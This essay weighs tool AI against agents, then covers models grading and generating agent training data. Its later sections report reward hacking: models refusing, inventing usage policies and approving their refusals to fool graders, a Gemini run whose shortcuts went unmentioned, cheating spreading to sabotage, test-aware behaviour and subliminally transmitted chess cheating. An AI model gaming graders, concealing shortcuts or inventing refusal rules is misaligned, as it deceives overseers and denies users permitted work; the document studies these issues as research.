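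Gwern adds what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to only answer questions. The best behaviour open to an agent must therefore be at least as good as the best open to a tool, and it will be better where action helps.

The mathematics is right, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and training may not produce either. Gwern explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. The comparison also requires enough training. An agent that uses a third of its training to learn how to act may predict less accurately than a tool that uses all of its training for prediction. Gwern accepts that agents can need much more computing power to train, and expects their advantage to grow as computers and datasets do.

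The proof also considers only performance. To an owner worried about accidents, an agent that usually refrains from acting is not equivalent to a tool that cannot act. The proof also compares an agent with a tool working alone. In Drexler's system, one service can choose the data from which another learns, so the whole system gets much of the benefit of an agent that chooses its own data. Drexler makes the reverse argument that comprehensive services include building and running agents, so by definition no agent can offer anything that the services lack. Each side can win by defining its own category broadly enough, which is a good reason to compare costs and results instead.

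The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build useful agents and doesn't insist on a human in every loop, but thinks that prediction from fixed data will do most of the intellectual work. Barak calls the predictor an "intelligence forklift" and estimates that training it took 99.9% of the computation that went into a system like GPT-3.5, with little added by the training that turned it into a chatbot. A developer can adjust a model trillions of times on existing data, but not if the model has to act and wait for a result each time.

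This is a good account of where such a model's knowledge comes from, but the share of computation is a poor measure of what each stage contributes, as AlphaGo's progress after it had learned to predict human moves suggests. The 99.9% figure also describes only one generation of models, and it falls as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Barak's view also gives the deferral argument little support, because the more of the work goes into the predictor, the less remains for anyone who wants to build an agent. If a system costs $100 million to train and only 0.1% of that turns a predictor into something more active, the last step costs about $100,000.

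### Can research be divided up?

Drexler's model depends on dividing large tasks into parts that separate services can do well. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the idea with Drexler several times, expected services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

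Ngo gave the example of writing those comments. He needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and which kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how an understanding service and an essay-writing service could share that impression. He allowed that an AGI might still have parts, as a brain does, but expected a system that learns its own division of labour to outperform one whose parts have roles that people can specify and understand.

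Something also has to coordinate the services. In the translation example, somebody decided that cheaper translation was worth a research cycle and will decide what to try if all 40 candidates fail. A service that took over these decisions would need broad knowledge and skill in planning, and it would have to follow its plans through, possibly for months. Ngo thought that such an overseer could be dangerous because it could use all the other services to reach its goals. It would be close to a strong agent even if every service under it were a tool.

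Drexler expected people to keep making the strategic decisions, because these are rarely urgent and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. Ngo replied that a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's advice has no reason to stay. Shah thought that people would still check the advice, much as a driver checks that a Google Maps route doesn't include a closed road. Ngo thought this made the AI system the chief executive and the people its board of directors, which has real power but doesn't run the company.

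Shah also doubted the division of labour among services. In computer vision and language, networks trained on a whole task had overtaken systems that engineers had assembled from parts. Shah expected services to come first, because they need less computing power, and single systems to outperform them later. Two years later, Shah specified that each task has some threshold of data, computing power and model size above which the single system does better on the kind of work it was trained for, and that harder tasks have higher thresholds. Services would therefore keep handling the hardest tasks of the day while single systems took over the rest. Drexler answered that general ability consists of many tasks with few links between them. Organic chemistry and ancient Greek, for example, have so little in common that training one system on both has no obvious benefit.

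Large language models have settled part of this in Shah's favour, since the same model can discuss chemistry, translate Greek and write code. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his review of the report four years later, Drexler wrote that these models had weakened, though not decisively, the argument that a general agent must be more complex than a set of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to reach than he had believed, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. But he pointed out that developers still adapt a general model to particular jobs through further training and instructions. One model could now fill the first five roles in the research cycle, with different instructions for each. The services remain separate only because of the software around the model, which is easy to change.

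Drexler still holds the rest of his view. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he describes AI progress as the removal of friction from thousands of tasks. Researchers once worked out by hand how to adjust each new kind of network during training. Software that automated this mathematics let far more people build networks. Better methods of choosing training settings often cut the resources needed to find them tenfold or more. Removing one bottleneck brings only a small improvement, he writes, but removing all of them would be revolutionary. Amdahl's law predicts this, and it implies that the slowest remaining tasks matter most. Drexler regards coordinating the tools as one more task to automate, while Ngo considers it the task most likely to produce an agent.

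### Which tasks need an agent?

It is still unclear whether bounded services could pursue an unpromising idea for months, notice that a project is aimed at the wrong question, or divide computing power among rival projects.

Whether bounded services can do even these tasks affects the deferral argument in two opposite ways. If they can, they can speed up the invention of agents, but their owners will need agents less for research. If only a strong agent can do them, services will speed up research less, but every laboratory that reaches their limit will have a reason to build an agent. Researchers cannot tell from theory alone which case holds. A fair test would give the same research problems and computing budget to a set of short-lived services and to a system that works by itself for weeks, then check on which problems, if any, the second does much better.

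## Constitutional AI and later methods: models that grade the training of other models

In a research cycle like the one Drexler described, one service only judges what the others produce. Developers already use language models this way, as graders that supply the score in reinforcement learning. A grader's judgments help determine what a later model will try to do.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, is the best-known early example of using a model to grade another model's training. Companies then trained chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid workers compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions supplied the training score. Anthropic's workers had favoured evasive answers to harmful requests, so its earlier assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial.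 Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, and they wanted to change its objective without collecting new labels. They kept the human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harm with a model's judgements, guided by 16 short written principles called a constitution.

### Critique, revision and choice

The first stage began with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. When someone asked it for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers told the same model to criticise its answer, and it wrote that hacking was an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. They then told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against hacking. They repeated this critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, picking a principle at random each time. People had written 42,496 of these, and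 a model had written the rest. The researchers then trained a fresh pretrained model on all the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals. With large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference.

Grading began in the second stage, when the model from the first stage wrote two answers, A and B, to each prompt. A separate model received both answers and a principle, such as choosing the response "that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". It only had to continue the text with A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter.

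They used these judgements, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, to train a preference model, which gives any single answer a score *s*. In the standard form of such a model, the scores predict a comparison like this:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

The probability that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. If the grader had given A a probability of 0.9, training would push the difference up towards 2.2, where the function gives 0.9. In the last step, the assistant wrote new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to raise their scores.

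In one variant, the grader reasoned in writing before it chose, which led it to assign almost all the probability to one answer every time. An assistant trained on these labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. At 60%, the formula gives a difference of only about 0.4 between the two answers' scores, which indicates the better answer without exaggerating how much better it is.

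Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. But the researchers had told these workers to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had rewarded evasion. Better instructions, rather than a better judge, may therefore explain part of the advantage.

### What the grader contributes

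The 2022 grader fits the definition of a tool very well. It had no memory of earlier comparisons and no means of acting, and people decided what to do with its output. It could also influence its successor's goals without having any goals itself. When the assistant became too accusatory, Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage this, and the assistant's behaviour seemed to improve.

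AI feedback saved a lot of labour. At a minute each, 182,831 comparisons would take one person about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. But as Bai and colleagues point out, human feedback had already automated part of the process, since a preference model rather than a person scored each answer during reinforcement learning. AI feedback also removed the need to go back to people whenever the objective changed.

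The successor in this case was a chatbot, which is only weakly agentic. To produce stronger agents, developers had to use the method to grade something more like action, which they did over the next few years.

### Specifications and rubrics

During reinforcement learning, the Constitutional AI assistant received only scores based on the principles, not the principles themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described a way to teach a model the rules directly. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, then had it answer prompts that included the relevant parts of a written safety specification. A grader that also had access to the specification filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the specification from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to recall the rules and reason about them without being shown them. The same grader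 supplied scores in the reinforcement learning that followed. The method required no hand-labeled answers, and OpenAI reported that its o1 model became better both at refusing harmful requests and at accepting harmless ones.

A safety specification covers a whole range of conversations, while a rubric lists what a good response to one particular task should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, using reference answers as a guide. If *c* is 1 when a response meets a criterion and 0 when it does not, and *w* is the criterion's weight, the simplest reward is:

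*r* = Σ *w*·*c* / Σ *w*

Suppose responses to a question about chest pain are graded on four criteria. A response has to tell the patient to call an ambulance (essential, weight 1.0) and avoid recommending a dangerous remedy (pitfall, 0.9). It should list other warning signs (important, 0.7) and may explain the likely tests (optional, 0.3). A response that meets only the first two criteria scores 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66.

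In the version that worked best, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics from different writers, using HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations that comes with rubrics by doctors. They trained on 3,500 prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader gives a mark with no rubric | 23.9% |
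| Grader compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by doctors | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

Given a good reference answer, a model could write rubrics about as useful as those written by doctors. Human expertise still mattered as a source of those reference answers. The size of the gains is less certain, because in the main experiments the same model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers in both training and testing.

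In *AMARIS* (2026), a model revises the grading rubric during training without human help. It can add, delete, merge or reweight criteria, but it cannot change a fixed "anchor" set, which keeps the model being trained from drifting too far. People can therefore leave most of the detailed work of setting objectives to a model and still control a few rules.

### Grading a whole run

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and grading every step by hand is expensive. The steps also depend on one another. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which studies computer-using agents, requires a grader to identify each step's subgoal, whether that subgoal was feasible at the time, and whether the step made progress.

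Most training methods use something simpler. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains agents to answer research questions by searching through text and images. A grader compares the final answer with the known correct one and gives a mark *a* between 0 and 1. The reward for the run is:

*r* = max(0, *a* + *b* − *p*)

Here *b* is a bonus for completing the task and *p* adds up penalties for bad habits, such as repeating a search. A half-right answer (0.5) with a bonus of 0.1 and penalties of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.4. One penalty applies to unsuccessful runs that stop after very few searches, so the reward favours an agent that keeps trying, even though the grader only compares two answers.

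Other methods apply the earlier techniques to whole runs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) provides pairs of runs, one better than the other, on which developers can train a preference model much as Anthropic did with pairs of answers. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) uses a grader with a rubric as the only source of reward for long tasks involving many software tools. Agents learned better from small graders with rubrics than from much stronger graders with generic instructions. So a grader does not need to match the best available models if a person or another model has broken the task into clear criteria.

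Models that grade agents agree with people fairly often. In *ParaAgent* (2026), people labelled 100 runs, and the grader matched 89% of their verdicts on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on usefulness. But these runs were good examples of how to do the tasks, so the test is weaker evidence of how the grader would treat a bad run that looked good, which training might produce.

Longer runs may also require graders to go beyond the tool stage. A grader with only the transcript cannot verify an agent's report that it has repaired a file. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests graders that are themselves agents and can examine the environment where the work took place, so such a grader could open the file. The need to supervise agents is therefore a reason to build more agents, though a grader that checks one run and stops is still only weakly agentic.

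### How grading errors reach the successor

A grader's random mistakes do limited damage. If it scores each run 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail and gets a random 15% wrong, good runs average 0.85 and bad runs 0.15, so training still favours the good ones. Consistent mistakes are much worse, because training strengthens any habit that exploits them. For example, in 2022, when Anthropic's assistant was trained for too long, it learned to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

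In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the marks of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller models to reproduce them on a scale from 0 to 9. Some of these small graders gave a mark at once, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then used each grader to train another model and had gpt-oss-120b mark that model's outputs.

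The graders performed similarly on a fixed set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large judge, a 14-billion-parameter grader that scored answers without reasoning first reached about 88, and a 4-billion-parameter grader that reasoned first reached about 86. In training, however, models trained by the non-reasoning graders got higher and higher scores from their own grader while the large judge's scores for them began to fall. For models trained by the reasoning graders, the large judge's scores rose too.

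When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment approving of the refusal. This fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the usual judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing questions, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The graders' instructions already included a rule against answers designed to win marks. A weak model can evidently learn to exploit a much stronger grader's weaknesses if training gives it enough attempts.

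Preference models learn some of their errors from people. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write rubrics that would reproduce the choices of OpenAI's preference models. One preference model had learned from people much like ordinary ChatGPT users. Its rubric rewarded concrete results even when they contained small inaccuracies, and favoured accepting the user's assumptions. Another preference model, for web pages, preferred an attractive page with broken buttons. The rubrics matched only about 76% of the first preference model's choices, so they describe it incompletely, but they let developers look for such biases before using the preference models in training.

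*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This can happen because a shortcut the model doesn't mention can earn more reward than honest work. Suppose that honest work earns 0.4 on average, a shortcut earns 1, and the penalty for mentioning the shortcut is 0.5. The shortcut then earns 0.5 if the model admits it and 1 if it doesn't.

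*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more of the findings from Google's safety report. The 61% refers to how often words associated with cheating appeared in the reasoning. Signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. If cheating itself also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. This was a small run, separate from any released model. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning, since reasoning remains more useful for catching misbehaviour if it is not trained directly.

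Whether a model games its tasks may also depend on how capable it believes the grader is. *Why do models task game* found this effect in experiments with DeepSeek v4 Pro. Better graders might therefore discourage cheating as well as catch it, but a model that expects a weak grader may behave worse.

It is less clear how far a habit of cheating spreads. In an Anthropic experiment, models that learned to cheat in training went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the work with publicly available models, which consistently learned to cheat but showed the wider misbehaviour only in some tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three measures that worked against the wider misbehaviour in the original experiment, including preventing the cheating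 and making safety training more varied. A grading error that rewards cheating can therefore produce a narrow bad habit or, less predictably, something closer to a bad goal.

### Removing the human bottleneck and setting limits

Graders make it easier to train agents, and they matter most for work with no automatic check, such as research reports or medical advice. Gunjal and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt, so a single pass through 20,000 prompts needs 320,000 judgements, more than any panel of doctors could supply during training. The first useful programming agents did not depend on graders, because automatic tests could score their code. Graders make agents stronger partly by widening the range of tasks they can learn from.

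Computing power also partly replaces human labor as the bottleneck. Liu and colleagues used four machines, each with eight processors, to train a model for about 120 hours, and another four to run the reasoning grader. *AgentTune* (2026), a software package for training agents, uses its large grader mainly for evaluation, because using it on every run would slow training too much for a small gain. For training, it provides a small, fast model that imitates the large one's scores. The small model is cheaper than either people or a large grader, but probably easier to fool.

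Graders are also one of the main ways developers restrain agents. The same reward can include criteria for finishing the job and for asking before deleting anything. Written criteria are much easier to inspect than thousands of private human judgements. Researchers are also beginning to measure the effects of graders. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a given trait more common.

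So far, though, the method has probably done more to make agents capable than to keep them within limits. In *Long-MDR*, the grader has a correct answer to compare with. Nobody has a similar answer key for whether an agent respected its user's wishes at each of 300 steps, so mistakes about restraint are harder to find.

Harmlessness training has also lagged behind how people use the models. Anthropic found that nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training environments were chats without tools, although people were already using Claude as an agent. It later added tools and more varied instructions to these environments. Another problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

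A developer who wanted to delay strong agency could have graders reward models for stopping early, handing decisions back to people and keeping to short tasks. Existing techniques would work for this with different grading criteria. But a competitor could just as easily leave those criteria out, and would probably get a more useful agent for the same money.

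## Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2: models that write the tasks on which agents are trained

To train an agent by reinforcement learning, developers need environments: real or simulated settings with tasks and a scoring rule. An environment for a travel agent might include a database of hotels, functions for searching and booking, a customer's request, and a program that checks the final booking. Language models now write much of this material. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) cites the technical reports of five leading Chinese models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, as evidence that synthetic data forms the core of reinforcement learning for agents.

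### Why people cannot write enough environments

Agents learn from a very large number of attempts, and the environment must be reset after each one. Airlines would not let a model in training book and cancel thousands of flights, and many services have no interface for software. Agents also need varied environments. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that training a small model in only ten environments made it much worse at using software. Their main training runs used 526 environments and up to 98,000 attempts.

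People have built few suitable environments by hand. τ²-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents, has three, which simulate an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The environments that Wang and colleagues generated average about 2,000 lines of code, so to build a thousand by hand, programmers would have to write about two million lines, plus sample data and a checker for every task.

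### Kimi K2: invented software and simulated users

The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes one solution in its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). In this work, a "tool" is a function that a model can call, for example to look up a share price. The process had five steps:

1. Moonshot collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real software tools from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Models invented over 20,000 more, working down from broad fields such as financial trading and robot control to particular applications.
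2. Moonshot made thousands of agents by combining different selections of tools with different written instructions.
3. For each agent, a model wrote tasks of varying difficulty. Every task had a rubric that described success, the expected use of tools and points to check along the way.
4. The agents attempted the tasks. Other models wrote the messages of users with various personalities, and a simulator produced the software's responses. The simulator kept track of what the agent had changed and sometimes returned a partial failure.
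5. A judge model compared each recorded run with its rubric and discarded the failures.

This process produced tens of thousands of examples, which Kimi K2 learned to imitate before its reinforcement learning began. Because a simulator can respond unrealistically, Moonshot also used real computing environments for programming tasks, where the agent's code ran and automatic tests scored it.

Kimi K2 solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and scored 66.1 on τ²-bench. Moonshot credits the generated examples with significant improvements in tool use, but these scores reflect all of the model's training, so they are weak evidence of how much the examples contributed.

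### DeepSeek-V3.2: an agent that builds environments

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, used about 85,000 tasks to train its model as an agent. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists four kinds:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Origin of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Existing material |
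| General tasks | 4,417 | Generated | Written by models |

Models wrote about 64% of the requests, but only about 5% of the requests used an artificial environment. The real environments also required automated work. For software repairs, an agent installed each program and its dependencies. DeepSeek accepted the result only if the known repair made at least one failing test pass and didn't break any tests that already passed.

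To create the general tasks, DeepSeek gave an agent a category, such as trip planning, and an isolated computer with a command line and a search tool. The agent gathered data, stored it in a database and wrote functions to read it. It then wrote a simple task, a program to solve it and a program to check the solution. The solving program could reach the data only through the functions, so a successful check showed that an agent with the same functions could do the task. If the check failed, the agent corrected one of the programs. It then made the task harder over several rounds, adding functions as needed.

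DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

### One task from start to finish

In DeepSeek's published example, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou in October 2025, without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. Everything must be in the city where the traveller stays that day. The rules for the second day depend on the hotel's price. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the two meals together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. The agent has 14 functions for looking up hotels, transport, weather and so on, and one for submitting its plan.

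The agent does not see the checker, which could work like this:

```
def check(plan):
    if has_repeats(plan) or has_wrong_city(plan):
        return 0
    hotel, lunch, dinner, ticket = second_day(plan)
    best = max(lunch.rating, dinner.rating)
    worst = min(lunch.rating, dinner.rating)
    meals = lunch.price + dinner.price
    if hotel.price >= 800:
        ok = meals < 350 and worst >= 4.0 and ticket < 120
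    elif hotel.price >= 500:
        ok = best >= 4.0 and ticket < 180
    elif hotel.price >= 200:
        ok = best >= 3.2
    else:
        ok = True
    return 1 if ok else 0
```

Suppose the agent makes five attempts that differ only on the second day (prices in yuan, ratings in brackets):

| Hotel | Lunch | Dinner | Ticket | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 860 | 120 (4.3) | 240 (4.6) | 90 | Rejected: the meals cost 360 |
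| 860 | 120 (4.3) | 210 (4.1) | 90 | Accepted |
| 620 | 120 (4.3) | 240 (4.6) | 90 | Accepted: no limit on meals |
| 620 | 120 (3.9) | 240 (3.8) | 90 | Rejected: neither restaurant reaches 4.0 |
| 150 | 60 (2.8) | 80 (2.9) | 300 | Accepted: no price or rating rule applies |

The last plan passes because neither the request nor this version of the checker limits prices or ratings on the second day if the hotel costs less than 200 yuan. An agent that found this gap during training could learn to book a very cheap hostel for that day to escape those limits, though it would still have to avoid repeats and stay in the right city.

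Finding a valid plan is much harder than checking one. With ten cities that each have 20 hotels, 50 restaurants and 30 attractions, there are about 2 × 10²¹ possible trips without repeats, but checking one trip takes a few dozen look-ups.

The training method compares attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* earns reward *R*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of 16 attempts pass, the mean is 0.125, so each success has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure −0.125. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, which is why DeepSeek removed the tasks that its model never solved.

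### How much generated tasks improve agents

A model can write tasks that it usually fails to solve. When DeepSeek tested models on 50 of the general tasks, the model that had generated them solved only 12% on the first attempt, while GPT-5 solved 62%. Writing the tasks was probably easier for the model than solving them because it built each problem and its solution together, one condition at a time, while it could see the data.

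To measure the benefit, DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 that had not yet had reinforcement learning and trained it only on the generated general tasks. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use, including τ²-bench. Reinforcement learning on search and programming alone brought no improvement on these tests, even though it used real environments, which were far more numerous than the generated ones.

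In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) generated programming tasks by breaking working software. An agent installed each of 128 programs and ran its tests. The researchers then introduced faults in several ways and kept those that made at least one test fail. A language model wrote a bug report for each fault. This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted some of the tasks, and Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, on 5,016 of Claude's successful runs. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. The tasks account for only part of this gain, because the smaller model also benefited from learning from a strong teacher.

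In a smaller comparison, Yang and colleagues trained models on runs from equal numbers of tasks of each kind. The score was 8.8% when a language model had introduced the faults by rewriting a function, and 8.6% when a simple program had introduced them by deleting conditions or changing operators, so a language model was evidently unnecessary for this part of the work.

Real faults may still make better training tasks. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) built tasks from real software changes and used them to raise another Qwen model's score on the same benchmark from 22.0% to 64.0%. It also found that training on the SWE-smith tasks improved models slightly less than training on a much smaller collection of real ones. Automation can help turn real faults into tasks too, as DeepSeek's installing agent shows.

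Wang and colleagues did the most complete test of fully generated environments. They started with the names of 100 popular websites, from which GPT-5 produced 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop. For each scenario it wrote ten tasks, then a database, sample records, about 35 functions and code to check the results. The whole process cost about $57 per 100 environments. GPT-5 also judged the attempts, using evidence from the checking code. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3, measured in billions of parameters, and tested them on benchmarks that had played no part in designing the environments:

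| Test | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 (calling functions) | 54.9 → 64.5 | 53.8 → 65.9 | 61.3 → 70.2 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 15.8 → 22.6 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 36.7 → 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe (real services) | 6.2 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 11.2 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

The models improved on all three tests, but mostly on short tasks. The middle-sized model's score rose from 53.6% to 80.3% on the simplest BFCLv3 problems, but only from 43.9% to 45.0% on the hardest. These results are good evidence that generated environments can make a model better at using unfamiliar software, but much weaker evidence that they can produce the long-term planning of a strong agent.

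The same model also got worse at refraining from a function call when no function fitted the request, and its score fell from 76.4% to 70.8%. Wang and colleagues think this happened because their reward always encouraged tool use and penalised refusals. The training tasks had left out cases in which the right response is to stop or ask the user, and this made the successor readier to act. Developers could correct this by generating such tasks.

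Other generated environments have done worse. Training in environments where GPT-5 imitated the software's responses and no real code ran slightly lowered the middle-sized model's BFCLv3 score, though it raised the largest model's. Training on a rival set of 191 generated environments raised the middle-sized model's τ²-bench score to 39.4% but lowered its BFCLv3 score to 36.8%.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

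Developers can check whether a generated task works, but a model's output may contain patterns that this check would miss. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model acquires a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, and trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of these. The student never saw the instruction about the animal. They asked the student 50 questions, such as which animal was its favourite, 100 times each. In one case, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

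This normally requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction. The likely explanation is that the teacher's internal bias towards an animal also slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student with the same internals can most easily reproduce those numbers by adopting the same bias, whereas in a different model the same numbers correspond to some other adjustment.

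*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports an exception to this condition, in which preferences for trees and colours passed between different small models when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities rather than only from its chosen words.

Favourite animals and trees are very simple traits, as Nature Asia notes in its summary of the original study. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a trait closer to a safety problem, cheating at chess. Their teacher model played against a program that it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. The researchers altered the teacher's internal activity until it won 90.6% of games, then had it produce 100,000 lists of numbers. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared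 with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers that had not learned to cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning reliably spreads traits. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it leaves the model's original numbers unchanged and trains a small addition to them. It disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. The student's preference for wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard introduction it had seen in training. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA, so their chess result doesn't show whether the effect occurs when the whole model is trained.

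The risk to a successor depends on how it uses its predecessor's output. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, programming and other fields from the same base model, then trained the final V3.2 on their answers. The shared base model meets the main condition for subliminal learning, so a specialist with a hidden habit of cheating might pass it on in answers that look good. SWE-smith carries less of this risk because Claude and Qwen do not share a base model. Reinforcement learning in a generated environment should also carry less risk, because the successor learns from the scores of its own attempts rather than by imitating the generator's words.

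### How agentic the generators are

Some of this work does not require an agent. In *ReSyn* (2026), a model receives a few keywords and writes one program that generates puzzles and another that checks the answers. Wang and colleagues sent GPT-5 a fixed sequence of requests, so it never chose what to do next. Ordinary software ran the resulting code and, if it failed, sent the error message back to GPT-5 for correction, up to five times.

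DeepSeek's generator was an agent, since it searched for data, ran programs and decided how to make tasks harder. But it was weakly agentic, because it worked within a category it was given and stopped when the environment was ready. DeepSeek has since divided this work among more agents. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), one agent builds an environment and removes anything that would reveal the answer, several others attempt the task, and another checks the environment and the attempts for errors and ways to cheat.

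In *Agent-World* (2026), from ByteDance and Renmin University of China, agents built 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. After each round of training, the system tests the successor, identifies its weak skills and generates new tasks to train them. This partly automates the choice of what the successor should learn, though people still design the process, choose the broad subjects and supply the computing power.

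### If models could only answer single questions

A rule that allowed models to answer only one question at a time would affect task-writing less than it might seem. In Wang and colleagues' process, the database, sample data and main program worked on the first attempt 88.3%, 88.2% and 86.8% of the time. If failures were independent, about 68% of environments would pass all three stages without correction. Discarding the rest would raise the cost of a working environment from about 57 cents to 84 cents. Or people could send the error messages back to the model themselves. A thousand environments would need about 370 corrections, which would take about 60 hours at ten minutes each.

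But code that runs can still be wrong. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that an agent could carry out only 48.6% of the tasks in websites that a model had generated without checks. Claude found at least one bug in 83% of a sample of Wang and colleagues' environments, even after these had been automatically corrected, although the bugs blocked only 11.5% of the tasks.

Tasks that a model writes in a single pass would also tend to be too easy. *AutoGym* (2026) observes that models of similar ability can generally solve them, so they would help a weak model catch up but do less for the best ones. A model can get around this by writing, in one answer, a program that generates puzzles of any size, as in *ReSyn*. Replacing DeepSeek's agent would be harder for collecting real data and installing thousands of programs, and people would have to do much of that work.

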